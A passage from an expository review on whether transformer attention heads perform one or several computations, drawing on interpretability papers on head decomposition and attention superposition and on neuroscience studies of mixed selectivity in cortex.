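The years have dropped out, and the component needed no information from any other head. There are two jobs and two output directions, so nothing overlaps inside the head. (Other heads might also write along u_1, which would cause overlap in the residual stream, but that is a separate matter from how this head stores its jobs.)

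A neuron can't do this because its output is always its activation times one fixed vector. A later component can therefore recover the activation but not what caused it.

This argument assumes that n is positive, which is almost always true when a neuron is strongly active. The numbers a_i and b_i in a head can have either sign, so two jobs could even share a single output direction, with one using positive values and the other negative ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks the weights of a four-layer model into rank-one parts, reports indications that even a single part can similarly have two jobs. Some parts seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input had a strong positive or a strong negative match with the direction the part reads.

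The jobs share one attention pattern even if their output directions are separate. Both a_i and b_i use the same weights A_{ij}, and a single softmax makes those weights add up to 1. Suppose the first job needs information from position p and the second from position r, and that the head can also put weight on the first token, which has a score of 0.

| Score of p | Score of r | Weight on p | Weight on r | Weight on first token |
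|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the first job has lost most of its strength even though nothing about p has changed. When the head attends to r, the second job can also leak into the first unless the vector at r has almost no component along v_1. The "keep … in bay" example shows this leak.

A head's jobs can avoid this competition if they are used at different positions. This seems true of the line-width head, since no token is at once the end of a year, the end of a split word and a line break. Head 1.4's jobs do sometimes compete, and the researchers who studied it needed a separate category for rows in which it split its attention between recent tokens and an induction match.

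Competition between tokens can also be part of the computation. Luger and colleagues point out that a head that always gives A a higher score than B will attend to A if it is present and to B otherwise. Someone who tested the head on prompts with only A and then on prompts with only B would see two jobs, but one rule with a fallback would describe the head better. Luger and colleagues don't know how common this is, because they have examined one pair of tokens at a time.

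### Taking a name mover apart

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for several jobs inside head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers from the Mary and John task. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts with perpendicular directions. The head's QK matrix has 64 such parts. They gave every part in the model a mask between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to switch off as many parts as possible while keeping the model's predictions on the task close to the original. About 9% of the parts remained, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70.

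They interpreted three of the parts in head 9.6:

- Part 1 (mask value 0.53) gives the first token of the text a far higher score than any other token.
- Part 7 (0.64) separates names from actions. Names such as "Kevin" score +3.52 on average, and words such as "went" score −4.44.
- Part 28 (0.97) picks out names, especially at their first mention. "Kevin" scores 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

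Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations. But all this evidence comes from one task, and the three computations contribute to a single attention score. Favouring names, avoiding verbs and preferring a first mention all help to find the name that should come next, so they could easily be steps in one job.

The descriptions of the parts are also rough. Part 28 scores "and" between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than it scores the second "Kevin", so it responds to more than names. Singular value decomposition always produces perpendicular parts, whether or not the model's own computations are perpendicular. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating each direction as a meaningful subroutine, and that their method doesn't fully establish what each one causes.

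Ahmad and colleagues' best causal evidence comes from a different task, in which the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with a pronoun. Several heads have OV directions that promote gendered words. The researchers replaced the activations along these directions with the average for the opposite gender. This turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". Both changes became reliable when they also amplified the directions fivefold. One of the heads, 9.7, has one direction for words like "his" and another for words like "their". A single head can therefore have separable outputs, as the algebra allows, though promoting two kinds of pronoun are hardly two unrelated jobs.

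### How much attention the main operation takes

A different approach is to measure how a head divides its attention. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, did this for all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on passages from four novels. Oskin first set aside resting attention, the weight that heads put on tokens such as the start-of-text marker when they have little to contribute. This made up 60% of the total. Oskin then sorted the rest into twelve operations according to where the attended token was. The operations include attending to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 places back, to the token that induction would pick out, and to content words further away.

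In the median head, the most common operation took only 23% of the remaining attention. Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse and one as nearly pure, and concluded that every head runs several operations at once.

The categories can't support that conclusion, because they record where a token is and not why the head attends to it. A head that finds the subject of each verb follows one rule, but its attention would be spread over several distance bands. The same would be true of the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, which attends to whichever earlier token the model is about to predict. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, the number of nearly pure heads rose from one to 191, all of which attend to nearby text. The census may also miss real jobs. It treats line breaks as resting tokens, so it would not count linking one line break to the previous one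 as a job.

The 23% figure is still a reason to doubt simple labels. If someone calls a head a "previous-token head" because of where it attends most, the label may cover less than a quarter of the head's active attention on ordinary prose. The figure is much less useful for deciding how many functions the head has, especially since Oskin didn't test these operations by ablating heads.

Translation models also provide some evidence of multiple uses. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads in several small models that attend to more than one relation between words, or improve translation when researchers make them attend to more than one. It calls some of them "general-purpose" heads. In some cases, though, the two relations differ by a single token position. Making a head attend to a relation also shows what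 the head could contribute, which may not be what it normally does.

### What it would take to split a head

Methods that learn a dictionary of features can make one job look like many, because a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found that, for two kinds of dictionary trained on MLP layers, the number of features in use rose almost in step with the dictionary's size. The paper's own method, which divides the weights into parts, used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts regardless of how many were available. A raw count of features per head would therefore depend heavily on the size of the dictionary.

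This problem is less likely to affect the GPT-2 small survey because a person grouped the features before counting. For example, all of head 6.9's top ten features were induction features, and these counted as one kind of behaviour. Feature splitting could even have hidden some jobs, since a head's top ten features might all be narrow versions of its main job.

A related problem affects methods that replace an entire attention layer with simpler units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, in which each unit writes along a single direction. Copying needs many output directions, one for each kind of token the head might copy. Luger and colleagues note that these methods therefore split copying across many units, although it might make more sense as a single behaviour.

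A more direct test would be to split one head. Luger and colleagues suggest starting with a head such as the line-width head and finding weights for three new heads that each isolate one behaviour and together reproduce the original head's output.

Three new heads can reproduce the original head's output without separating its behaviours. If the attention weights stay fixed, the output depends linearly on the OV matrix, so any three matrices that sum to it will reproduce the head exactly. The difficult part is giving each new head its own attention pattern, so that it is active only for its own behaviour.

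The softmax limits how well one head can be split into three. Three new heads have three separate softmaxes, so their attention weights add up to 3 instead of 1. Wherever two jobs compete in the original head, the new heads would perform both at full strength, and their sum would be too large. An exact split is therefore realistic only for jobs that rarely compete, which makes the line-width head a good candidate and head 1.4 a poor one.

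The test should also include a double dissociation, a standard of evidence from neuroscience. Removing the part that handles years should harm only that task, and likewise for the part that handles line breaks. Without this evidence, the parts might just be a convenient way to divide up one mechanism, as they may well be in head 9.6.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) come closest to splitting a head into parts that each handle one behaviour. They divide the weights of GPT-2 small into 442,368 rank-one parts and link each part to a feature that it reads or writes. In induction head 5.5, they found one query part active on names and one key part active on the tokens after names. Deleting this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. Researchers still need to show that the head's other behaviours survive such a deletion, and that a small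 set of parts, one for each behaviour, adds up to the original head. The parts in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* usually span several heads, so they don't divide up any single head.

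## The case that computations are spread across heads

If one computation spans several heads, dividing each head into finer parts won't isolate it. On this view, the head is the wrong unit, so giving a head several labels fails for the same reason as giving it one.

Suppose that later layers need a vector f, and that two heads in the same layer write

$$h_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(f + g), \qquad h_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(f - g), \qquad h_1 + h_2 = f$$

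where g is some unrelated vector. Both heads add to the same residual stream, so g cancels and later layers receive only f. Someone who studied the first head alone would find that it writes g as strongly as f, and might list both as its functions. An ablation would seem to agree, because removing this head leaves f at half strength and adds −g/2 to the stream. Yet the intact model never uses g.

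The tiny model that Adhikari trained on the Mary and John task comes close to this, since one head writes the sum of two names and the other mostly writes their difference. Each head still has a description that a person can follow. Adhikari kept the number of parameters the same when adding the second head, so the improvement didn't come from a bigger model.

Some functions need several heads, at least if later layers read the result in a simple way. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) cites an observation by Viswanathan that no single head followed by a linear classifier can compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. But a single head followed by a neural network can approximate almost any function if the head has enough dimensions or numerical precision.

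### Toy models of attention superposition

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, researchers trained one-layer models on random tokens with a few planted patterns. In one kind of pattern, if 0 appeared earlier, 4 follows 1 and 5 follows 2. One head can't handle both cases by attending to 0, because its OV circuit reads the same vector from 0 whether the current token is 1 or 2. When there were more of these patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. The researchers called this attention head superposition.

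Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* described how two heads can handle a large number of such patterns without error:

- The first head always attends to the current token and promotes whatever would complete the pattern, such as 4 after 1.
- The second head attends to 0 if it is present and then writes nothing. If 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output.

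The first head's prediction therefore survives only when 0 is present. Studying the first head alone would not reveal this condition. But the two heads together apply one conditional rule, so it is less clear that the layer has squeezed extra computations into too few heads. The researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word. They also noted that trained models divide the work less neatly, with each head taking a subset of the patterns.

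The retreat matters because a computation can fail to match individual heads even when the model has enough heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* has a similar ambiguity. The two heads in its model solve a task that requires information from several earlier tokens, using nested if-else rules based on which tokens are present. The heads compute the answer jointly, but again this may just be a clever use of two heads.

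Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a cleaner case of compression, in which a model represented five "attentional features" with two heads and arranged the features in a regular geometric pattern. The effect tended to disappear unless each feature's OV circuit was sparse (mostly zeros). The model received the five attention patterns as inputs and learned only how to mix them. A real head must produce its pattern with its own QK circuit and softmax, so this experiment doesn't show that real heads could form the same mixtures.

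Researchers can sometimes undo the spreading when they know which patterns a layer was trained on. *Gated Attention Blocks* trained a four-head layer on five patterns and found that four patterns were each handled by a single head, while the fifth was spread across all four heads. It then trained an eight-head replacement to reproduce the layer's output, with a penalty whenever several heads passed information between the same two positions. Each pattern ended up in one head. However, the paper didn't establish that the replacement works internally like the original, and researchers don't have a list of patterns to look for in language models.

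### Independent computations that share heads

Experiments with synthetic data can also test what happens when a model must track several unrelated things. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token encoded one output from every process, but nothing about the token revealed this. To predict well, a model had to keep an estimate of each process's hidden state.

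Each process had a three-dimensional state. Tracking every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. In the model trained on independent processes, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in activations, and the model represented the processes in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, finds that this arrangement doesn't require one head per process. The task constrains only the total that all heads contribute to each process's subspace, so the heads can produce that total in many ways.

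A made-up example with two heads shows how freely computations can be spread across heads. Process 1 needs information only from position p, and process 2 only from position r. An OV circuit can scale what it sends to each subspace separately, including by a negative factor.

| | Weight on p | Weight on r |
|---|---|---|
| Head A's attention | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Head B's attention | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Process 1 receives 1.5 × A − 0.5 × B | 1 | 0 |
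| Process 2 receives 1.5 × B − 0.5 × A | 0 | 1 |

Both heads attend to both positions and write to both subspaces, so each looks like an imprecise mixture, but together they do exactly what is required. Two specialised heads, one attending only to p and the other only to r, would give later layers the same result.

The ICML study introduces a measure, effective subspace attention, that combines attention patterns with what the OV circuits send to a given subspace. It can recover a precise, theoretically predicted computation even when the individual attention patterns are illegible. This is a serious problem for calling a head "uninterpretable" or "polysemantic" after looking at it alone, because the head may be one term in an interpretable sum.

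The study finds that some heads specialise in one process, some combine with other heads to serve one process, and some contribute to several. The outcome depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the generating process, which roughly determines how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades. If this influence fades at the same rate in two processes, one attention pattern can serve both, which presumably reduces the pressure to specialise.

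This setting is useful because the researchers know the right answer in advance. There is no known list of independent processes for natural language, so the study shows that shared circuits can emerge from training, but not how common they are in language models.

### Dividing the weights instead of the heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looks for shared computations in a model trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, works as follows:

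1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, plus a small remainder. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. A second network estimates how important each part is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours solutions in which few parts are important at any one position.
3. The method weakens the unimportant parts by varying amounts and checks that the model's predictions barely change. It chooses some of these amounts at random and searches for others that do the most damage.

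The test is adversarial because it searches for damaging combinations of parts to remove. Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be a much easier test to pass, because if two parts cancel each other, removing them together would have no effect. In the opening example, removing both g/2 and −g/2 leaves the sum unchanged, but removing only one changes it. An account that omits both would reproduce the output but leave out something the model does.

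In one of the paper's examples, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59 after "The princess lost". An easier version of the test finds six parts that are enough to raise this to 0.90. But a search for a damaging way to restore some of the omitted parts brought the probability below 0.0005. With a larger set of 150 parts, the probability was still 0.44 under a similar attack. A short list of parts can therefore be sufficient for a behaviour and still be a poor description of how the model produces it.

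The full decomposition has 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 are in use and an average of 205 matter at any position. It is only a rough account of the model. Running the model with only the parts judged important raises its loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original reached after 8% to 12% of its training compute. In the worst-case test, the KL divergence from the original predictions rises from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160, so combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can matter a great deal.

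### One mechanism in several heads

Because the method divides a layer's whole query matrix at once, one part can affect every head. The attention score in head h, before scaling, becomes a sum over pairs of query parts c and key parts d:

$$s^{h}_{ij} = \sum_{c,d} (v_c^{\top} x_i)\,\bigl[(u_c^{h})^{\top} R_{i-j}\, u_d^{h}\bigr]\,(v_d^{\top} x_j)$$

Here v_c and v_d are the directions that the two parts read, which are the same for all heads. The vectors u_c^h and u_d^h are the slices of those parts for head h, and the matrix R accounts for the distance between the two positions. A query part thus reads one direction from the residual stream and passes the result to the heads with different strengths and directions.

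In the second layer, which the paper examines most closely, no query or key part is confined to one head, and most have nonzero weights in all six. This is weak evidence of shared computation, as the paper acknowledges. A query part writes 128 numbers for each head, so confining it to one head would mean setting the other 640 to zero, and nothing in training directly rewards that. Training can also favor combining heads. If two heads read the same direction on the same inputs, one shared part counts once towards the total that training penalizes, while two separate parts would count twice.

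The causal evidence is stronger. Head 1.1 looks like a standard previous-token head, but several other heads in the same layer also attend to the previous token. The same pair of parts, query part 316 and key part 329, drives this behaviour in all of them. Both parts are important on more than 96% of tokens, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. Removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where such attention had been moderate or large. Part 316 was the only query part whose removal produced a large drop.

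This shows that calling head 1.1 "the previous-token head" overstates its role in a job that several heads do, but not that the heads depend on one another to do it. Within a layer, each head computes its own scores and softmax, so another head's slice of a query part can't affect where head 1.1 attends. At least on the QK side, these heads could be doing similar things in parallel, in which case deleting a part that spans all of them would disable them all at once.

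Real cooperation between heads would have to appear in what they write. The researchers compared the heads' OV circuits and found little sign of duplication. Most heads seem to read different information from the previous token and write it to different subspaces, although the researchers describe this evidence as weak. A division of labour would make sense because the residual stream has 768 dimensions and one head can read at most 128 of them, so several heads attending to the same token could together pass on more information than any one of them.

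The label is also incomplete for head 1.1, which gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Some of the rest involves syntax boundaries. Query part 316 also interacts with key part 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and a few common words such as "the" and "and". This pair affects almost every head in the layer, but at different distances. In head 1.1 it seems to increase a boundary token's attention to itself, while another head can attend to boundaries many tokens back. The researchers suggest that this information helps with tasks such as closing brackets, though they haven't traced how later layers use it.

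Another query part in the layer is less widely shared. It responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", mainly when "it", "there" or "here" came before them. It operates mostly in one head, less in a second, and has negligible weight in the others. The first head could reasonably keep a label for this behaviour, as long as the label didn't imply that the head does nothing else.

### Does this count as attention superposition?

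*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* appeared in April 2026. A month later, Luger and colleagues reported that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. The two papers are compatible because a computation can involve several heads without being in superposition.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the term "attention head superposition" only when a layer's computations outnumber the heads they are spread across. Its detailed case studies cover three behaviours in a layer with six heads. The layer uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, few enough that their directions would fit in the 128 dimensions of a single head. There may be many more computations among the possible pairs of parts, but nobody has counted them or shown that they compete for heads.

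Luger and colleagues are looking for something slightly different, a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. They rule out the heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 decide when to break a line, because each makes sense alone even though the group does something complex. The previous-token result doesn't meet that standard either, because a head's attention to the previous token is visible in its own attention pattern. The illegible heads in the ICML study come closer to meeting it, but those models learned from synthetic sequences.

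Luger and colleagues also say they would be interested in a second kind of case, where many heads each have a clear main function and a further behaviour is hidden in their weaker activations. This would make labelling heads especially difficult, because every head could pass a check of its strongest examples.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues were more confident in an earlier Anthropic update, *Progress on Attention*, which reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in an 18-layer model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each learned feature could use any combination of the layer's heads, and compared it with a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same level of error, the one-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed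 unrelated.

That is good evidence that features draw on several heads in a real model. But redundancy could produce some of the same gap. If three induction heads copy tokens similarly, a feature restricted to one of them misses the others' contributions, and the replacement needs extra features to capture them. Jermyn and colleagues did find that induction features relied mainly on known induction heads.

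The same explanation might apply across layers. A single dictionary trained on the heads of two layers needed roughly half as many active features as separate dictionaries for each layer. Jermyn and colleagues had chosen those two layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, which makes overlap between them likely. They read the result as evidence that representations span layers. That may be right, but representations could span layers even if there were no more computations than heads.

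Researchers have found real models in which heads share a job, and toy models in which several heads together hold a computation that can't be seen in any one of them. They have not yet found a computation hidden this way in a real model. Sharing is already a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust a head's label, because a correct description of one head may be little help in predicting whether the behaviour would stop without it.

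### Looking for better units

Researchers who accept that heads are poor units of analysis have tried several replacements. The sparse autoencoders from the GPT-2 small survey can find a feature even if it is spread over several heads, but they describe only the layer's output. Jermyn and colleagues point out that the features have no fixed assignment to heads and that the method can't explain how attention patterns form.

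Jermyn and colleagues' own replacement is the multi-token transcoder. Each feature has a direction to detect at the earlier position, a set of weights for combining the attention patterns of the layer's existing heads, and a direction to write at the later position. The weights can be negative, so some features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single head can do this, because a softmax produces only positive attention weights. The method shows what information moves and where it goes, but it takes the original attention patterns as given.

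Low-rank sparse attention, from He and colleagues, learns new patterns as well. It replaces the heads in a layer with thousands of much simpler units and allows only a few to be active at a time. In the model Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in each layer, and 64 are active on each token.

The best example from He and colleagues is an eight-billion-parameter Llama model adding 36 and 62. Three units carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One indicates that the number is between 27 and 43, another that its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third that its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. No unit represents the number alone, so even with simpler units, researchers have to examine a group to understand the computation.

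About 25% of the units that He and colleagues learned are spread over several of the original heads. One unit, which promotes "you" when an earlier passage suggests it, draws almost equally on two heads in Pythia-160M. Both are induction heads, so this looks more like a function the two heads share than a hidden one. The 25% figure also implies that most units aren't spread over several heads, which supports using heads as a rough guide to where a computation happens. But the figure depends on the method, which splits a broad behaviour such as copying across many units.

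Even the right unit may not have a simple label. Luger and colleagues expect some attention features to have high rank, meaning they match or move many kinds of information at once. They suggest many features might need only two to six dimensions, while others might need nearly as many as a whole head. The answer-selection head could be an example.

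## Mixed selectivity in the brain: why neurons with several roles can be useful, and how common they are

Neuroscientists have long disputed whether single neurons have single functions, a question much like the one about attention heads. In the second half of the twentieth century, they recorded cells in visual cortex that fired for a line at one angle or for movement in one direction, which encouraged them to look for equally clear roles elsewhere. In prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and decisions, they found many cells with mixed selectivity, meaning that their firing changes with several things at once, such as what the animal sees, the rule it is following and the movement it is about to make.

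The usefulness of mixed selectivity and its frequency need separate evidence, because it could be useful but rare, or common without serving a purpose.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

A neuron is selective for a variable if its average firing rate changes with that variable. Suppose an animal hears a tone that is low (a = 0) or high (a = 1) while a light is off (b = 0) or on (b = 1), and write r(a, b) for a neuron's firing rate. The neuron has

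- pure selectivity if its rate depends on only one of the variables;
- linear mixed selectivity if its rate depends on both but is a sum of separate responses, r = f(a) + g(b);
- nonlinear mixed selectivity if no such sum fits.

With two binary variables, there is a simple way to tell. For a pure or linear mixed neuron, switching on the light changes the rate by the same amount whether the tone is low or high, so

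$$r(1,1) - r(1,0) - r(0,1) + r(0,0) = 0$$

Any other value means the neuron is nonlinear. The last two neurons in the table below are nonlinear, with values of 1 and −2.

| Tone a | Light b | Pure: a | Linear mixed: a + b | Product: ab | Exclusive-or: a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Whether a neuron counts as mixed or pure depends on which variables the experimenter picked. If a and b were the pitches of two successive tones, the exclusive-or neuron would fire whenever the tones differ. It would count as nonlinearly mixed if the variables were the two pitches, and as pure if the variable were whether the tones differ.

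### Fourteen classifications or sixteen

The argument for mixing starts from a simple model of the neuron that receives the signals, called the readout neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. The four conditions in the table allow 2⁴ = 16 yes/no classifications. How many of these can the readout neuron perform?

With one pure neuron for a and one for b, the readout can compute 14 of the 16 functions of a and b, all except exclusive-or (XOR) and its opposite. For XOR, the readout must fire when only a is 1 and when only b is 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold θ. It must stay silent when both are 0, so θ can't be negative. But then the two weights add up to more than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the readout also fires when both are 1, which XOR doesn't allow. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out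 the opposite function.

Adding a linear mixed neuron doesn't help, because the readout could already form a + b by itself. Adding the product neuron makes all 16 classifications possible. For any desired answers y₀₀, y₁₀, y₀₁ and y₁₁, the readout can use

$$y = y_{00} + (y_{10} - y_{00})\,a + (y_{01} - y_{00})\,b + (y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00})\,ab$$

and fire when y exceeds one half. For XOR this reduces to a + b − 2ab.

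The two pure neurons place the four conditions at the corners of a square, where no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The product neuron lifts one corner out of the plane. The four points then span three axes instead of two, and a flat surface can separate any group of them from the rest. Neuroscientists call this an increase in dimensionality, the number of independent directions needed to describe a population's activity across conditions.

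The shortfall grows quickly with the number of variables. Pure neurons allow 104 of 256 classifications with three binary variables, but only 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%, with four.

All this assumes a simple readout. A cell that multiplied its inputs could compute XOR from pure neurons, and real neurons may do something like this in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The product neuron in the example also has a tidy response. It fires in exactly one of the four conditions, so someone could reasonably call it a specialist for "high tone with the light on".

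### Monkeys remembering two objects

In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues tested the theory on recordings of 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both and their order through a delay. In some blocks, the monkey then saw a second sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In other blocks, it saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. There were four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second and two kinds of test, which makes 24 conditions.

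Many cells combined these variables nonlinearly. One responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly when the monkey expected the recognition test. Another responded mainly to objects A and D when they came second, but only before the recall test and only if C had come first.

A population of cells with mixed selectivity can carry information that no single cell appears to have. Suppose a cell fires for object C before the recognition test and for object D before the recall test. Its average rate is the same for both tests, so it would not count as selective for the type of test in a standard analysis. But if we know from other cells which object the monkey saw, we can tell from this cell which test is coming.

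Rigotti and colleagues looked for information of this kind by adding noise to each neuron's responses until the neuron's average response no longer differed between the two tests, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. They tried to decode the kind of test from the whole population. Accuracy was at chance early in the trial but rose as the monkey had more to remember. They could also still decode each object after removing single neurons' selectivity for it.

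This result shows that the population contains the information, but no single readout neuron could extract it perfectly. If every neuron has the same average for both tests, so does any weighted sum of the neurons, and no threshold on that sum can give the correct answer in all 24 conditions.

A second analysis, of the original responses, deals with the readout more directly. With 24 conditions there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible classifications. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of them, N_c, a linear readout could perform on trials held back from its training. They converted this into a dimensionality with the formula

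$$d = \log_2 N_c$$

so that d reaches its maximum of 24 when every classification is possible. (The score isn't a count of axes. In the tone-and-light example, pure neurons score log₂ 14, or about 3.8, although the four points lie in a plane.)

During the delay after the second object, the recorded population's dimensionality levelled off at about 24, while that of simulated pure neurons with the same amount of noise stayed below 8. It stayed low because the activity of pure neurons can vary in only seven independent directions, however many neurons there are: three for the first object, three for the second and one for the kind of test. Adding neurons that mix these variables linearly doesn't increase that number. A linear readout needs 23 directions to perform every classification of 24 conditions.

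Rigotti and colleagues added artificial neurons to the population to find where the curve levelled off. They made each one from a real neuron by swapping the object labels, so a response to object A might become a response to object B. They checked that the swapping itself didn't add dimensions, but the method assumes that the cortex contains similar cells for other objects.

High dimensionality alone doesn't prove that the responses are diverse mixtures. Twenty-four cells that each respond to a different single condition would also score 24, since a readout can implement any classification by adding up the right cells. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the recorded neurons typically responded in many conditions, and that those responding in the fewest contributed little to the dimensionality.

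### What happens when the monkey makes a mistake

Rigotti and colleagues had enough of the monkeys' errors to analyze only in the recall test, which has 12 conditions, and only for 121 neurons. On correct trials, the dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12. On error trials, it fell significantly, although the identities of both objects were just as easy to decode, so the monkeys' prefrontal cortex evidently still held that information.

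Rigotti and colleagues then split each neuron's response into a linear and a nonlinear part. After they removed the linear part, dimensionality was still higher on correct trials than on error trials, but removing the nonlinear part made the difference negligible. The drop in dimensionality on error trials therefore comes from a weaker nonlinear component, not from changes in average firing rate or in the variability of single neurons.

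This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing is related to performance, but it is correlational. Nobody removed the nonlinear component in a living monkey to see whether errors followed. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that signals unrelated to the task may have disturbed the mixing, and they argue on theoretical grounds that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to such disturbances than purely selective ones. A lapse of attention could then reduce the dimensionality and, separately, cause the mistake.

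### The cost for generalisation

A readout that can make every possible distinction may also pick up distinctions that it should ignore. Suppose that a readout must learn to report whether the tone is high, and that the light is always off during training. It receives input from a pure neuron for a, a pure neuron for b, and an XOR neuron whose response has strength g. With the light off, the XOR neuron simply follows the tone, so it looks like a second useful source of the answer. A learning rule that prefers small weights will use both, which gives

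$$y = \frac{a + g^2 x}{1 + g^2}, \qquad x = a + b - 2ab$$

In training, y is exactly 0 for a low tone and 1 for a high one. When the light is on, the XOR neuron reverses its response to the tone, and the outcome depends on how strong that response is.

| Strength g of the XOR neuron | Output for low tone, light on | Output for high tone, light on | Result with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
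| 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | correct |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | correct |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | can't tell the tones apart |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | reversed |

Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) related this trade-off between generalisation and discrimination to sparseness, roughly how few conditions each mixed neuron responds to. If each neuron responds to only one condition, a readout trained with the light off learns nothing about the cells that are active when the light is on.

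The row for g = 0.5 suggests a compromise. The readout generalises correctly, and the three neurons together still allow all 16 classifications, because a weak nonlinear component is enough to lift the fourth corner out of the plane. However, the XOR signal is weaker, so noise can hide it more easily. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues cite work by Bernardi and colleagues (2020) on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex for the point that a representation can generalise well and still be as separable as possible. So a population can have both flexibility and generalisation, even though there is a tension between them.

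### Specialised groups in orbitofrontal cortex

Whether most neurons have mixed selectivity is harder to settle. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Lorenzo Posani recalls a surprisingly heated argument about it at a 2023 conference session.

A population of neurons is categorical if its neurons fall into groups with similar response profiles, and category-free if the profiles vary continuously or at random. A categorical population need not be made up of purely selective neurons. For example, a hundred neurons that all respond to the same mixture of tone and light form one category, although none of them responds to only tone or only light.

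The best-known evidence for specialists comes from orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals weigh options. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) reported that frontal neurons in rats fall into types that each encode a single decision variable. In monkeys choosing between goods such as different juices, researchers have described some neurons that encode the value of one option, others that encode the value of the chosen option, and others that encode which good the monkey chooses. In contrast, Raposo and colleagues (2014) found a population of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rodents that did not fall into distinct types.

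These results don't strictly conflict, because the studies examined different brain regions and used different tasks. The recording method may also matter. Liam Paninski, a statistician at Columbia University and co-author of the mouse survey by Posani and colleagues, told The Transmitter that a single electrode can miss the quieter neighbours of a strongly responding cell, and that these neighbours respond to a range of stimuli. If so, older studies would have overestimated how many neurons are specialists.

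If a researcher assigns each neuron to the variable that fits it best, the neurons will end up in categories even if the population has none. In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) proposed an algorithm to check whether such categories are real. It groups the neurons once without reference to any variable and once by the variables they seem to encode, then measures how well the two groupings agree.

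A network model shows how both sides could be partly right. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 networks of excitatory and inhibitory units on several kinds of choice between goods. Most task-related units had mixed selectivity, but a smaller set of "expert" units each tended to encode one variable, and these variables matched those reported in monkeys. An experimenter who analyzed only the clearest cells would therefore report specialists, even if most cells had mixed selectivity.

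However, this result follows partly from how Battista and colleagues selected the experts. They used a strict selectivity criterion, and if one variable explains nearly all of a unit's activity, an unrelated variable can't explain much of it. The finding that such units exist is therefore more informative than the finding that they are exclusive.

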